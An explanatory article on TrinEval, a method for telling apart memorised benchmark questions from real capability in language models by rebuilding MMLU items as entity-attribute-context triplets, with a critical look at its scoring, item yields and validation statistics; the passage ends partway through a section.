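# Separating memorisation from capability by extracting triplets from benchmark questions and rebuilding them as multiple-choice items

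## What has to be separated, and why a benchmark score cannot do it

*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrinEval, a method for estimating how much of a language model's performance on a multiple-choice test comes from knowing the subject and how much from having memorised the test's questions. A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a question by continuing it. That body of text may include the questions of well-known tests, since they are on the open web. In TrinEval, a second model reduces each question to the thing it is about, the property being asked for and any background needed. The model under test then answers from those parts and the original answer options.

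### How a model takes a multiple-choice test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an answer key that developers use to compare models. Xu and colleagues worked mainly with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and its test set has 14,079 questions. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing examination. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random would score about 25 per cent.

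Here is an invented question of the same kind. How long does Mercury take to orbit the Sun? (A) 88 days, (B) 225 days, (C) 365 days, (D) 687 days.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words or single characters. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the Mercury question and the word "Answer:", it might give 0.70 to the token "A", 0.15 to "B", 0.10 to "C", 0.04 to "D" and the remaining 0.01 to everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues counted the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, which here is A, the correct one. Accuracy is the share of questions on which that letter matches the key. TrinEval's capability score, F_c, uses the probability of the correct letter instead, so a model that gave these probabilities on the rebuilt question would score 0.70.

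The probability a model gives a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive token. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01, the product is 0.0036. For a whole paragraph the product becomes too small to handle, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, −0.11, −0.22, −0.69 and −4.61 add up to −5.63. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the model rated the token. Most of the −5.63 comes from the one unlikely token. TrinEval's memorisation score, F_m, averages the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens like this one.

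### How the questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) list four routes in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* A web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files. Blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions also repeat the questions. Fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions, may use question-and-answer collections that contain similar items. Finally, a developer may include the questions on purpose to raise a score.

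Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3, the largest model they tried, had memorised questions from their benchmark, MMLU. If it had, it should have been most accurate in the subjects whose questions it could best predict. But the correlation between a subject's average log-probability and accuracy was negative, at −0.43 without worked examples in the prompt and −0.56 with a few. They concluded that the model had not memorised the exact questions. However, each data point was a whole subject, so a scattering of memorised questions would barely have changed the correlation. The result also cannot be extended to models trained after MMLU had spread across the web.

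Later searches do find the questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for exact-match search in very large text collections. It flagged between 9.0 and 27.7 per cent of 1,000 sampled MMLU questions, depending on the collection. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a body of training text, reports screening about 62 million documents against nine benchmarks. MMLU had the most matches, with 117 documents that overlapped with 322 test items, so a tiny share of the text can expose hundreds of questions. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8 per cent, though a page on the web today need not have been in any model's training data.

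*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that even after the exact question is deleted from the training data, paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads and synthetic data can remain and still lead to its answer. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for benchmark questions. One training set contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles (the developers have since corrected this). For two programming benchmarks, they also collected training examples that posed the same problem as a test question in different words, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of them. They did not search for MMLU questions, so these rates do not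 apply to MMLU, but filters that look for matching strings can also miss reworded versions of its questions.

Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely clean training data at this scale. They treat contamination as a normal part of learning, like a student practising with old exam papers, and try to measure ability despite it.

### Three routes to the same letter

A model can arrive at "A" for the Mercury question in at least three ways. It may have stored the item itself, with its options and key, and continue the string. It may have stored the fact that Mercury's year lasts 88 days from encyclopaedias, textbooks and quiz pages. Or it may work the answer out from the facts that planets nearer the Sun have shorter years, Mercury is the nearest, and 88 days is the shortest option. All three earn the same mark, and only changing the question can distinguish them.

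| Version of the question | Stored item | Stored fact | Working it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Right | Right | Right |
| "How many days pass before Mercury has completed an orbit?" | Probably a guess | Right | Right |
| Original wording, options in a new order | May still give "A", now wrong | Right | Right |
| "A planet circles a star of the Sun's mass at four times the Earth's distance. How long is its year?" (new options, including 8 years) | Guess | Guess | Right |

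These are pure cases. A real model may use several routes at once, and it may still recall the stored item when the question is lightly reworded.

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish memorisation, comprehension and reasoning, although their "comprehension" includes any learned association that survives paraphrase, not only the recall of a fact. Their example from MMLU asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and a person who had never met the term could hardly work it out from the question. Reasoning is therefore mostly ruled out on items like this, and the uncertainty is whether a correct answer came from memorisation or comprehension.

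*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) provides direct evidence that stored text both helps and harms a model's performance. It gave nine models the first 40 per cent of each riddle's words and asked them to continue the riddle exactly. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88), but this might only mean that better models are better at both. A second analysis gives stronger evidence because it accounted for differences between models and between riddles. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 43 per cent higher, but its odds of solving an altered version, to which the stored answer no longer applied, were 24 per cent lower.

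The results on MMLU itself are noisier. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 questions, and the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5 to 56.4 per cent, but GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29.2 per cent on the original questions, so close to chance that an error in reading its answers seems more likely than a lack of knowledge. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous evidence of memorisation, because a clumsy rewording can make a question harder even for a model that never saw the original.

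### Storing a text and storing a fact

Memory and ability are fairly easy to tell apart on riddles, but on a knowledge test the ability is itself a matter of what the model has stored. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure what a model had learned in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so remembering an answer should not disqualify it. The test instead has to distinguish a stored text, which the model recalls only when prompted with something close to the original wording, from a stored fact, which it recalls however the question is phrased.

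*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures a distinction of this kind. By the paper's definition, a model encodes a fact if it produces the fact correctly more than half the time when given the Wikipedia passage that originally led up to it. The model knows the fact if it answers each of four questions correctly more than half the time, with two phrasings in each direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band first played at that club). Of the 2,150 facts tested, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent unless they could reason before answering. In an accuracy score, those failures would have looked like missing knowledge.

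They found that models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. TrinEval is also multiple-choice, so a model may get credit for facts that it could not have produced unaided.

Whether a model can use the facts in a text it has memorised depends on how the training data presents them. TrinEval takes its central idea from an experiment that showed this, by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and wrote six-sentence biographies. Because the people were invented, the training data could not accidentally include questions about them. The researchers trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other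 half. With one biography per person, always in the same order, the models could recite the texts almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies, in varied wording and with the sentences shuffled.

To find out where the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read them from its internal state at successive points in a biography. When the model had been trained on a single biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences (born on this date, studied at that university, therefore works here) rather than to the person. When the model had been trained on varied and shuffled biographies,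 the classifier could read nearly all six attributes before the text had mentioned any of them. A second test gave the model only the person's name, and success on it closely tracked success on the questions.

Xu and colleagues infer that if a model has mastered a piece of knowledge, the entity's name should be enough to retrieve it. They could not reuse the classifier, because it needs a known list of attributes and MMLU questions can ask about any attribute of any entity, so they put the query in words. Their test is looser than the original because a TrinEval item supplies the attribute, the context and four candidate answers along with the name. The original evidence also comes from models with under a billion parameters and largely template-written text, although Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with a one-billion-parameter model and 20 million people.

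Another of their results makes it hard to regard all contamination as cheating, because training on exam questions also let the model use other text it had stored. When they mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even though the text included only one biography of each person.

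Facts learned by rote can also become usable later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts in two phases. The facts covered five relations, such as "mother" and "capital", with 100 pairs of names for each. In the first phase the model went through the pairs 20 times in a bare form, "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] was a meaningless token shared by all facts of one relation. It then answered 36 per cent of ordinary questions about them correctly. In the second phase it went once through 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, in a single natural phrasing such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". Accuracy on ten phrasings not used in training rose to 76 per cent, and to 93 per cent when the second phase used two phrasings.

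All eight models in the study, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially after the second phase. More rote learning beforehand raised accuracy. For facts about authors, three rounds led to 35 per cent accuracy on new phrasings after the second phase, and ten rounds led to 98 per cent. The effect disappeared without the [X] token. It was also weaker in probabilities than in accuracy. With one training phrasing, the average probability of the right answer under new phrasings rose only from 0 to 0.17 after one pass. A probability-based measure such as F_c can therefore give a different impression from a count of right answers.

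This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, whose fine-tuning could not make the facts in single biographies retrievable. The likeliest explanation is that a model ties a fact to its subject when the two stand close together. In the experiment of Wu and colleagues, the answer always came straight after the subject and a constant marker. In the fixed-order biographies, only the birth date stood that close to the name, and it was the only attribute that the fine-tuned models could retrieve to any extent, at 33 per cent. A memorised benchmark question might likewise be either a string the model can only repeat or a fact it can use. Proof that the model has stored the question does not show which, so one has to ask for the same knowledge in another form.

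### The procedure in outline

TrinEval produces that other form by a fixed procedure. Its triplet consists of an entity, an attribute and a context. For the invented question, the entity is Mercury, the attribute is the time it takes to orbit the Sun once, and the context is empty because the question needs no background. The triplet does not include the answer, although the phrase "question-answer triplet" suggests that it does. In research on stored facts, including that of Wu and colleagues, a triplet usually consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and the object is the answer.

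The recipe is meant to break the stored wording and leave the other two routes open. A correct answer to a rebuilt item may thus come from a recalled fact or from reasoning, and F_c does not distinguish them. The work runs in six steps:

1. Extract: a capable model, the extractor, reads the original item and writes down the triplet.
2. Rebuild: the triplet and the original answer options together make the rebuilt item.
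3. Check: the extractor judges whether the triplet is sufficient and free of surplus material, gets one chance to repair it, and otherwise discards the item. Human annotators review a sample.
4. Score: the tested model answers the rebuilt item, which gives F_c, while F_m measures how firmly it has stored the text.
5. Estimate: the analyst compares results across items, or between original and rebuilt versions, to put a figure on how much rests on memorisation.
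6. Validate: Xu and colleagues put the benchmark's name and sample questions from it into the prompt to call up stored text, and found that F_m stayed lower for rebuilt items than for original ones. A more direct test, which they did not run, is to train a model on the original items on purpose and see whether the estimate registers it.

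## Extracting the triplet and rebuilding the question

### What the extractor does

Xu and colleagues give the extractor the original question, the text of the four options, the subject and the correct answer under the heading "Fact", and then repeat the question and the answer separately. The extractor must first write out why the answer is correct and which parts of the question lead to it. It then returns the entity (which the prompt calls the "Knowledge Keyword"), the attribute and the context. It should add context only if the entity and attribute are not enough to reach the answer.

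In the first attempt, every phrase in the triplet must appear word for word in the question, and nothing may come from the options, because an extractor that can identify the answer can easily include it in the triplet. For the Mercury question, an attribute such as "88-day orbit" would give the answer away.

The same model then checks whether its triplet has missed anything in the question, whether an expert in the subject could get from the triplet to the answer without seeing the question, and whether the triplet contains surplus material, including the answer itself. It writes a critique that ends with a single yes or no. The standard is fairly lenient, since the triplet only has to contain "most of" the information asked for. After a "no", the extractor tries again using the failed triplet and the critique, then checks the new version. A second "no" removes the item, so each item needs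 at most four calls to the extractor.

This is a weak check of whether the triplet is sufficient, because the model checking it is given both the question and the answer. It may also have memorised the item. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that risk, which is why they had people review a sample.

### A worked item

The paper's example comes from the MMLU subject of high school computer science. A subroutine is a part of a program that other parts can call. While it runs, the program keeps an activation record for it, a block of memory that holds data such as its local variables and the address to return to afterwards. The heap is a separate region of memory for data that may have to outlast the call. The question is which of four things an activation record usually leaves out: the values of local variables (A), a heap area (B), the return address (C) or the stack pointer for the calling record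 (D). The correct answer is B.

The extractor divides up the wording of the question as follows.

| Words of the original question, in order | Where they go |
|---|---|
| "Which of the following is" | Dropped |
| "usually NOT represented" | Attribute |
| "in a" | Dropped |
| "subroutine's activation record frame" | Entity |
| "for a stack-based programming language" | Context |

The rebuilt item opens with an explanation of the three fields and an instruction to answer with the letter of the correct option. The entity, attribute and context appear next, each on its own labelled line, followed by the four options with their original wording and letters. The tested model no longer receives a grammatical question, so it has to infer from "usually NOT represented" that it should pick the thing that is absent.

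Strictly speaking, this triplet should have failed the check. An activation record leaves out countless things, so nobody could infer "a heap area" from the triplet without the options, which the extractor does not see when it checks. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes "which" questions as a type that depends on the options for its meaning. A strict extractor would discard many of these questions that a lenient one would keep, so which items survive depends partly on how strictly the extractor applies the check.

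### Items that do not reduce to a triplet

Some multiple-choice questions consist of two statements and ask which are true. Here is an invented example. Statement 1: Mercury has no moons. Statement 2: Venus takes longer to orbit the Sun than Mars does. (A) True, True; (B) False, False; (C) True, False; (D) False, True. The answer is C.

This item has no single entity or attribute. If the extractor keeps only one statement, it loses half the question. It could instead make "Statement 1" and "Statement 2" the entity and copy both statements into the context. That version should pass the check, because it is complete and every word is needed. The procedure therefore either discards the item or leaves its wording almost unchanged.

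Calculations raise a similar problem. Suppose a cyclist rides 12 km at 18 km/h, rests for 10 minutes and rides another 9 km at 27 km/h, and the question asks for the average speed over the whole trip. The rides take 40 and 20 minutes, so with the rest the cyclist covers 21 km in 70 minutes, an average of 18 km/h. The entity is the cyclist and the attribute is the average speed, but the answer depends on all five figures, so the context has to contain nearly the whole question.

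This may explain why Xu and colleagues kept 1,282 of the 1,319 questions (97.2 per cent) in GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level arithmetic problems. A word problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so the extractor can pass the check by copying most of the text into the context. A high yield therefore does not show that extraction has removed the memorised wording.

### How many items survive

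The yield on MMLU is much lower. After removing duplicates, Xu and colleagues started with 14,006 questions.

| Extractor | Items kept | Share of 14,006 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max (September 2024) | 4,343 | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4,645 | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 5,905 | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6,115 | 43.7% |

Even the best yield leaves out more than half of the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 kept nearly a third more items than GPT-4o, so the number of discarded items depends on the extractor as well as the questions.

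An item survives only if a particular model can find a triplet in it and then approves that triplet, so the surviving items are not a random sample and probably lean towards short questions about a single thing. They may also be easier than average, since the two 2024 extractors could answer about 95 per cent of their own surviving items in at least one of the two forms.

Any result therefore applies to the surviving items and not to MMLU as a whole. For example, Xu and colleagues report that models may have memorised 20.5 per cent of MMLU's "knowledge points" by rote, but this is a share of the rebuilt items. With Qwen-Max's yield, the share for the whole of MMLU could be anywhere from 6.4 per cent, if the tested models had memorised none of the discarded items by rote, to 75.4 per cent, if they had memorised all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the yield alone is not enough to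 narrow the range.

An analyst can at least check how unusual the kept items are by having the tested model answer both the kept and the discarded items in their original wording. A large difference in accuracy would mean that the kept items don't represent the rest well. Reporting the share of items kept in each subject would also help. When two extractors give different results, a fair comparison uses only the items that both kept.

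### The capability score

As a formula, the capability score is:

F_c = p(correct letter | entity, attribute, context, options)

The vertical bar means "given", and the letter has to be the first token of the model's reply. F_c is more informative than a right-or-wrong score. A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.28 and each of the others 0.24 gets full marks for accuracy, although it is barely doing better than guessing.

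However, a letter's probability depends on more than the model's knowledge. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) finds evidence that models answer in two stages, first choosing an option and later connecting it to its letter. A model could therefore choose the right option but still give its letter a lower probability because of the second stage.

Many models also prefer certain letters or positions regardless of what the options contain. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the LLaMA and ChatGPT series chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each of the four positions in turn and found that some models avoided D. That experiment could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. *GYROval* (2026), a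 benchmark of cultural values, cites 2024 research that found the letter mattered more than the position.

These preferences largely cancel out in an average if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, but they still distort the F_c of single items. Suppose a model has learned none of the answers and always gives A a probability of 0.40 and the other letters 0.20 each. Its average F_c will be 0.25, as it should be for guessing, but its F_c will be twice as high on items with answer A as on the rest, so those items will appear better known.

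F_c is also hard to compare between models, because some models are much more overconfident than others. In a well-calibrated model, about 70 per cent of the answers given with 70 per cent confidence are right. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the average difference between confidence and accuracy on MMLU for 15 models. For Mistral 7B, the difference was 0.5 percentage points in the base model and 12.0 in the version trained to follow instructions. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 1.7 and 20.4. An F_c of 0.8 can therefore mean different things in a base model and a chat model, so the score is safer for ranking items within one model.

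Small models may also struggle with the layout. When *Mind the Gap* placed the options before the question, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU fell from 63.9 to 48.0 per cent, although the content was the same. A list of labelled fields looks even less like an ordinary exam question. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four models with five prompt formats and found that some were far more sensitive to the format than others. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. A low F_c may therefore be partly conversion loss, where the model has the knowledge but fails on the rebuilt item. Worked examples in the rebuilt layout would probably help, though Lee and colleagues found that even ten examples often did not make up for an unsuitable format.

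### When the first token is not the answer

F_c depends on the tested model starting its reply with an option letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. The model may start with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with a letter that is not its answer, as in "A possible answer could be C".

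Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, studied an extreme case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice item and asked how many readers out of 100 would answer it correctly, with a choice of five numbers. In 118 of 120 cases, Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was an answer letter, because the model began by answering the quoted item. The five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. Comparing only their probabilities still produces a forecast, but in a larger test with three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance. They became somewhat informative when the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

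The published template for rebuilt items has no closing "Answer:" to lead the model to a letter, so TrinEval is open to the same failure. Under the current formula, a model that starts its response with "The" would get an F_c close to zero however capable it is. Rescaling the four letter probabilities to sum to one would hide the problem, since it can turn tiny and perhaps meaningless probabilities into an ordinary-looking score. It is better to check the sum of the four raw probabilities for each item. Guo and colleagues treat a median sum below one half as a warning sign. If the sum is low, adding "Answer:" to the end of the prompt will often fix it.

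F_c also requires token probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide, according to *GYROval*. Xu and colleagues originally computed it for three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about seven billion parameters. For a closed model, an analyst can count right answers or repeat the same item with the options reordered, but both measures are coarser. Scoring the first token also prevents a model from reasoning before it answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.1 per cent on MMLU when it could reason first, about six points more than when it answered immediately.

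### How much of the original wording remains

In Xu and colleagues' own example, the rebuilt item keeps 29 of the original 36 words, or about four-fifths, which does not support their claim that the rebuilding "completely destructs the original token sequence". The triplet keeps 12 of the question's 19 words, in unbroken runs of three, four and five words, and the options keep all 17 of their words in the original order.

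This follows from the extractor's rules, which require exact phrases from the question. The rules for the second attempt are slightly looser and let the attribute and context reword information from the question. But the check that follows still tests whether the triplet uses the original text. The amount of rewording therefore varies from item to item, depending on which attempt succeeded and how strictly the extractor applied the check.

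Rebuilding changes the opening of the question and the order of its parts. This should stop a model that can only recite the item from its first words, but it may not stop one that recognises a distinctive phrase or the list of options. In contaminated training text, the options often appear directly before the answer, and the rebuilt item reproduces that list exactly. The result is carry-over, where the model still answers the rebuilt item from stored text and the answer is counted as capability.

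Models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) removed the questions from MMLU items, and models still chose the correct option more often than chance. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found the same for most models on many multiple-choice benchmarks. The models may have memorised the items, but they may also notice that one option is more precise than the others or does not fit with them. In either case, something other than knowledge of the entity raises F_c. An analyst can measure the effect by giving the tested model only the options and comparing the probability of the correct letter with F_c. If the two are similar, the triplet has contributed little.

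A test used by Reddy M and Karmakar could help to identify memorisation specifically. They hide one of the wrong options, tell the model which answer is correct and ask it to write the missing text. A model that has never seen the item is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording of a wrong option. Running the same test with the triplet in place of the question would show whether the model still recalls the memorised text when given a rebuilt item.

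### Knowledge that depends on a name

The triplet also keeps the name that the question uses for its entity. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's recall of a fact depends on which name the question uses. They collected 14,672 facts about entities with Wikipedia articles, such as a person's occupation or place of birth. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which lead, for example, from "NYT" to "The New York Times", and made 15,888 pairs of questions that differed only in the name. They put the questions to 13 models, which had to write the answer rather than choose it from a list.

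Every model got some facts right under one name and wrong under the other. Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question called him Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. Aliases and abbreviations, especially initials such as "NYT", caused the most problems, while differences in spelling, accents or punctuation caused the fewest. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was fully so.

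A pilot experiment with Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs from an earlier set of questions shows the size of the effect most clearly. The model was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7 per cent of all pairs, including many in which it was wrong under both names. In 7,106 pairs it was right when the question used the title of the Wikipedia article, but in 2,821 of these (39.7 per cent) it was wrong under the other name. In 608 pairs it was right only under the other name.

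Nishida and colleagues also estimated how often each name appeared in the training data of ten of the models. Accuracy was higher for entities that appeared often under any name, even after the researchers controlled for the frequency of the name in the question. For Pythia-12B, this partial correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the frequency of the name itself. Both correlations are weak, but mentions under other names should not have helped at all if models stored a separate set of facts for each name. Models seem to share some knowledge between names, but their access to it still depends on the name in the question.

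This makes a correct answer to a rebuilt item harder to interpret, because the model may be able to reach the answer only through the name in the original question. The activation record in the example is also called a "stack frame", and a model that succeeds with one term may fail with the other. But using a different name would not cleanly separate memorisation from capability either. The facts in this experiment did not come from leaked test questions, and models still could no longer recall many of them when the name changed. The effect may be smaller in TrinEval, because the options offer additional cues.

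### Other ways to rebuild an item

Letting the extractor reword the entity, attribute and context would remove more of the stored text. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) rewords whole questions for this purpose and compares each model's results on the two versions of an item. Comparing different models would be misleading, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more exposed to the benchmark. But rewording can also make a question harder, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that it changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. An analyst should count the changes from wrong to right too, because they give an idea of how much of a drop in score is only sensitivity to phrasing.

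Changing the order of the options is the easiest improvement. Four rotations place every option at every letter once, and averaging F_c over them removes the effect of a fixed preference for a letter. The model above that always gives A a probability of 0.40 would then score 0.25 on every item. Rotation also removes the advantage of having memorised only the answer's letter, but not that of having memorised its text. *PageRecall* (2026) asked each question with three orders of the options and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 85.4 to 90.2 per cent, but the sample was so small that this gain came from two changed answers. An option such as "both A and B" becomes wrong when the letters move. "None of the above" also has to stay at the end, and *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) found an option of this kind in 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions.

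Rewording the options would deal with stored answer text, but it can also change how likely a model is to choose each option. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored several paraphrases of each option by the probability the model assigned to the text. Using the highest-scoring paraphrase usually raised the scores of right and wrong options by similar amounts, so small differences between those gains determined whether accuracy rose or fell. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points in one test with a small model, where the wrong options gained slightly more, and rose by 4.0 points in another test, where the right options gained more. Even small shifts like these matter because many of the differences that an analyst would want to attribute to memorisation are also small.

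Writing new wrong options is a bigger change and makes the difficulty harder to control. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) tested human-written and model-written questions on students. Every wrong option attracted at least one student in 19 of the 33 human-written questions, 15 of the 33 written by GPT-4o and 9 of the 25 written by the weakest system. The samples are small, but they suggest that some model-written options are too easy to rule out. Models also tend to put the correct answer in certain positions when they write whole questions, and *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that they rarely chose D. Shuffling the options fixes this, but it does not remove misleading signals in the text of generated options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* attributes some models' below-chance scores, when they saw only the options, to these signals.

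*None of the Others* (2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right choice. A model can no longer succeed by associating the question with a stored answer, and has to reject the three remaining options. This is a harder task than the original item, so a lower score is not necessarily due to memorisation. The method works only for questions with one exact answer. It would work well for the activation-record item, because a student who understands the topic can rule out A, C and D. It would fail for a question that asks for the "best" of several defensible options.

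Removing the options would eliminate the cues they provide, but many questions make no sense without them. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on MMLU in two ways. When the prompt included the options and the models chose a letter, average accuracy was 63.6 per cent. When the prompt contained only the question and the researchers compared how probable each option was as its continuation, average accuracy was 40.1 per cent. This is a good reason for TrinEval to keep the options, despite the carry-over they allow.

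An analyst can also make several rebuilt forms of each item and average the results, which shows how much F_c depends on a particular wording. With three wordings and four option orders, the 4,343 items from Qwen-Max would require 52,116 runs of the tested model, which is feasible when each run produces a single token. Checking that all three wordings still mean the same thing takes more work, and if one extractor writes them all, they may share the same mistakes. Using different extractors would make shared mistakes less likely but leave fewer items, because every extractor would have to produce an acceptable triplet.

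## Checking that the rebuilt question tests the same knowledge

Rebuilding a question can leave out something the answer depends on, or make the right option easier to find. Suppose the original question is "Measured from one sunrise to the next, how long does a day last on Mercury, in Earth days?", with the options (A) 59, (B) 88, (C) 176 and (D) 243. The answer is C, but Mercury also turns once on its axis every 59 days. If the extractor keeps only "Mercury" and "how long does a day last", a model that knows both figures may well choose A.

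Hints are harder to spot than stated answers. Suppose a shop opens at nine and sells 12 red pens and 8 blue pens at £2 each, and the question asks for the total cost of the blue pens. An extractor that has the answer, £16, might keep only "8 blue pens at £2 each". This triplet should pass the extractor's check because it doesn't contain the answer, but the rebuilt question no longer tests whether the model can pick out the relevant figures.

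Either failure distorts the estimate of memorisation. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 original items correctly, 50 of them only because it has memorised the text. A perfect conversion would lower its score to 750. If the conversion also makes the model miss 30 items that it could answer without memorisation, the score falls to 720 and the analyst attributes 80 answers to memorisation. If hints instead lead the model to 30 extra correct answers, the score is 780 and the estimate falls to 20. Equal numbers of losses and gains would cancel out in the total, but F_c would still be wrong for every affected item.

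### Answering both forms

Xu and colleagues looked for both problems by having Qwen-Max and GPT-4o answer their own items in the original and the rebuilt form.

| Result | Qwen-Max | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both forms | 3,734 | 3,986 |
| Right only in the original form | 121 | 226 |
| Right only in the rebuilt form | 278 | 197 |
| Wrong in both forms | 210 | 236 |
| All items | 4,343 | 4,645 |

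Qwen-Max answered 4,133 items correctly in the original form, the rebuilt form or both, and GPT-4o answered 4,409. Each model answered about 90 per cent of those items correctly in both forms. Xu and colleagues conclude that rebuilding does not remove essential information, because the models answered few items correctly only in the original form. They also conclude that it does not add any, because the number answered correctly only in the rebuilt form is "comparable in general".

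The 90 per cent overlap is not far above what chance would produce. Each model answers about nine in ten items correctly in either form, so the two sets of right answers would overlap by about 83 per cent for Qwen-Max and 82 per cent for GPT-4o even if they were unrelated. The items that the models missed in the original form are more informative. Qwen-Max missed 488 and answered 278 of them (57 per cent) correctly after rebuilding, while GPT-4o missed 433 and answered 197 (45 per cent) correctly.

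### Whether the changes balance

Xu and colleagues did not test whether the two directions are comparable, but their counts are enough to do so. The right test is McNemar's (1947), which compares two percentages that come from the same cases. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to test whether compressing a model has made it less accurate.

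The test ignores every item with the same result in both forms, since those items cannot favour either one. Let b be the number of items right only in the original form and c the number right only in the rebuilt form. If rebuilding made no difference to accuracy, each changed item would be equally likely to fall in either group, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

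When there is no real difference, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. For small counts, calculating the coin-toss probabilities exactly is better.

For Qwen-Max, the statistic is (121 − 278)² / 399, or about 62. In 399 fair coin tosses, one would expect about 200 heads, give or take 10, and 278 is nearly eight times that margin above 200. The probability of so lopsided a split by chance is less than one in a trillion, so the two directions are not comparable for Qwen-Max. Its accuracy rose from 88.8 per cent on the original items to 92.4 per cent on the rebuilt ones, a gain with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.5 percentage points.

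For GPT-4o, the statistic is (226 − 197)² / 423, or about 2, which is well within the range expected by chance. Its accuracy fell from 90.7 to 90.1 per cent, and the interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 0.2. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' reading, but only for the total. If 100 triplets had lost information and another 100 contained hints, the test would still show no difference.

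Some of the changes are probably noise. Kübler and colleagues point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt even on its most deterministic setting, because small rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. When a model performs equally well on both forms, this noise should change about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It could explain part of GPT-4o's 423 changes, but not the imbalance in Qwen-Max's.

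### Why Qwen-Max did better on its own triplets

If rebuilding the questions helped a tested model as much as it helped Qwen-Max, the 3.6-point gain would hide a drop of the same size from lost memorisation.

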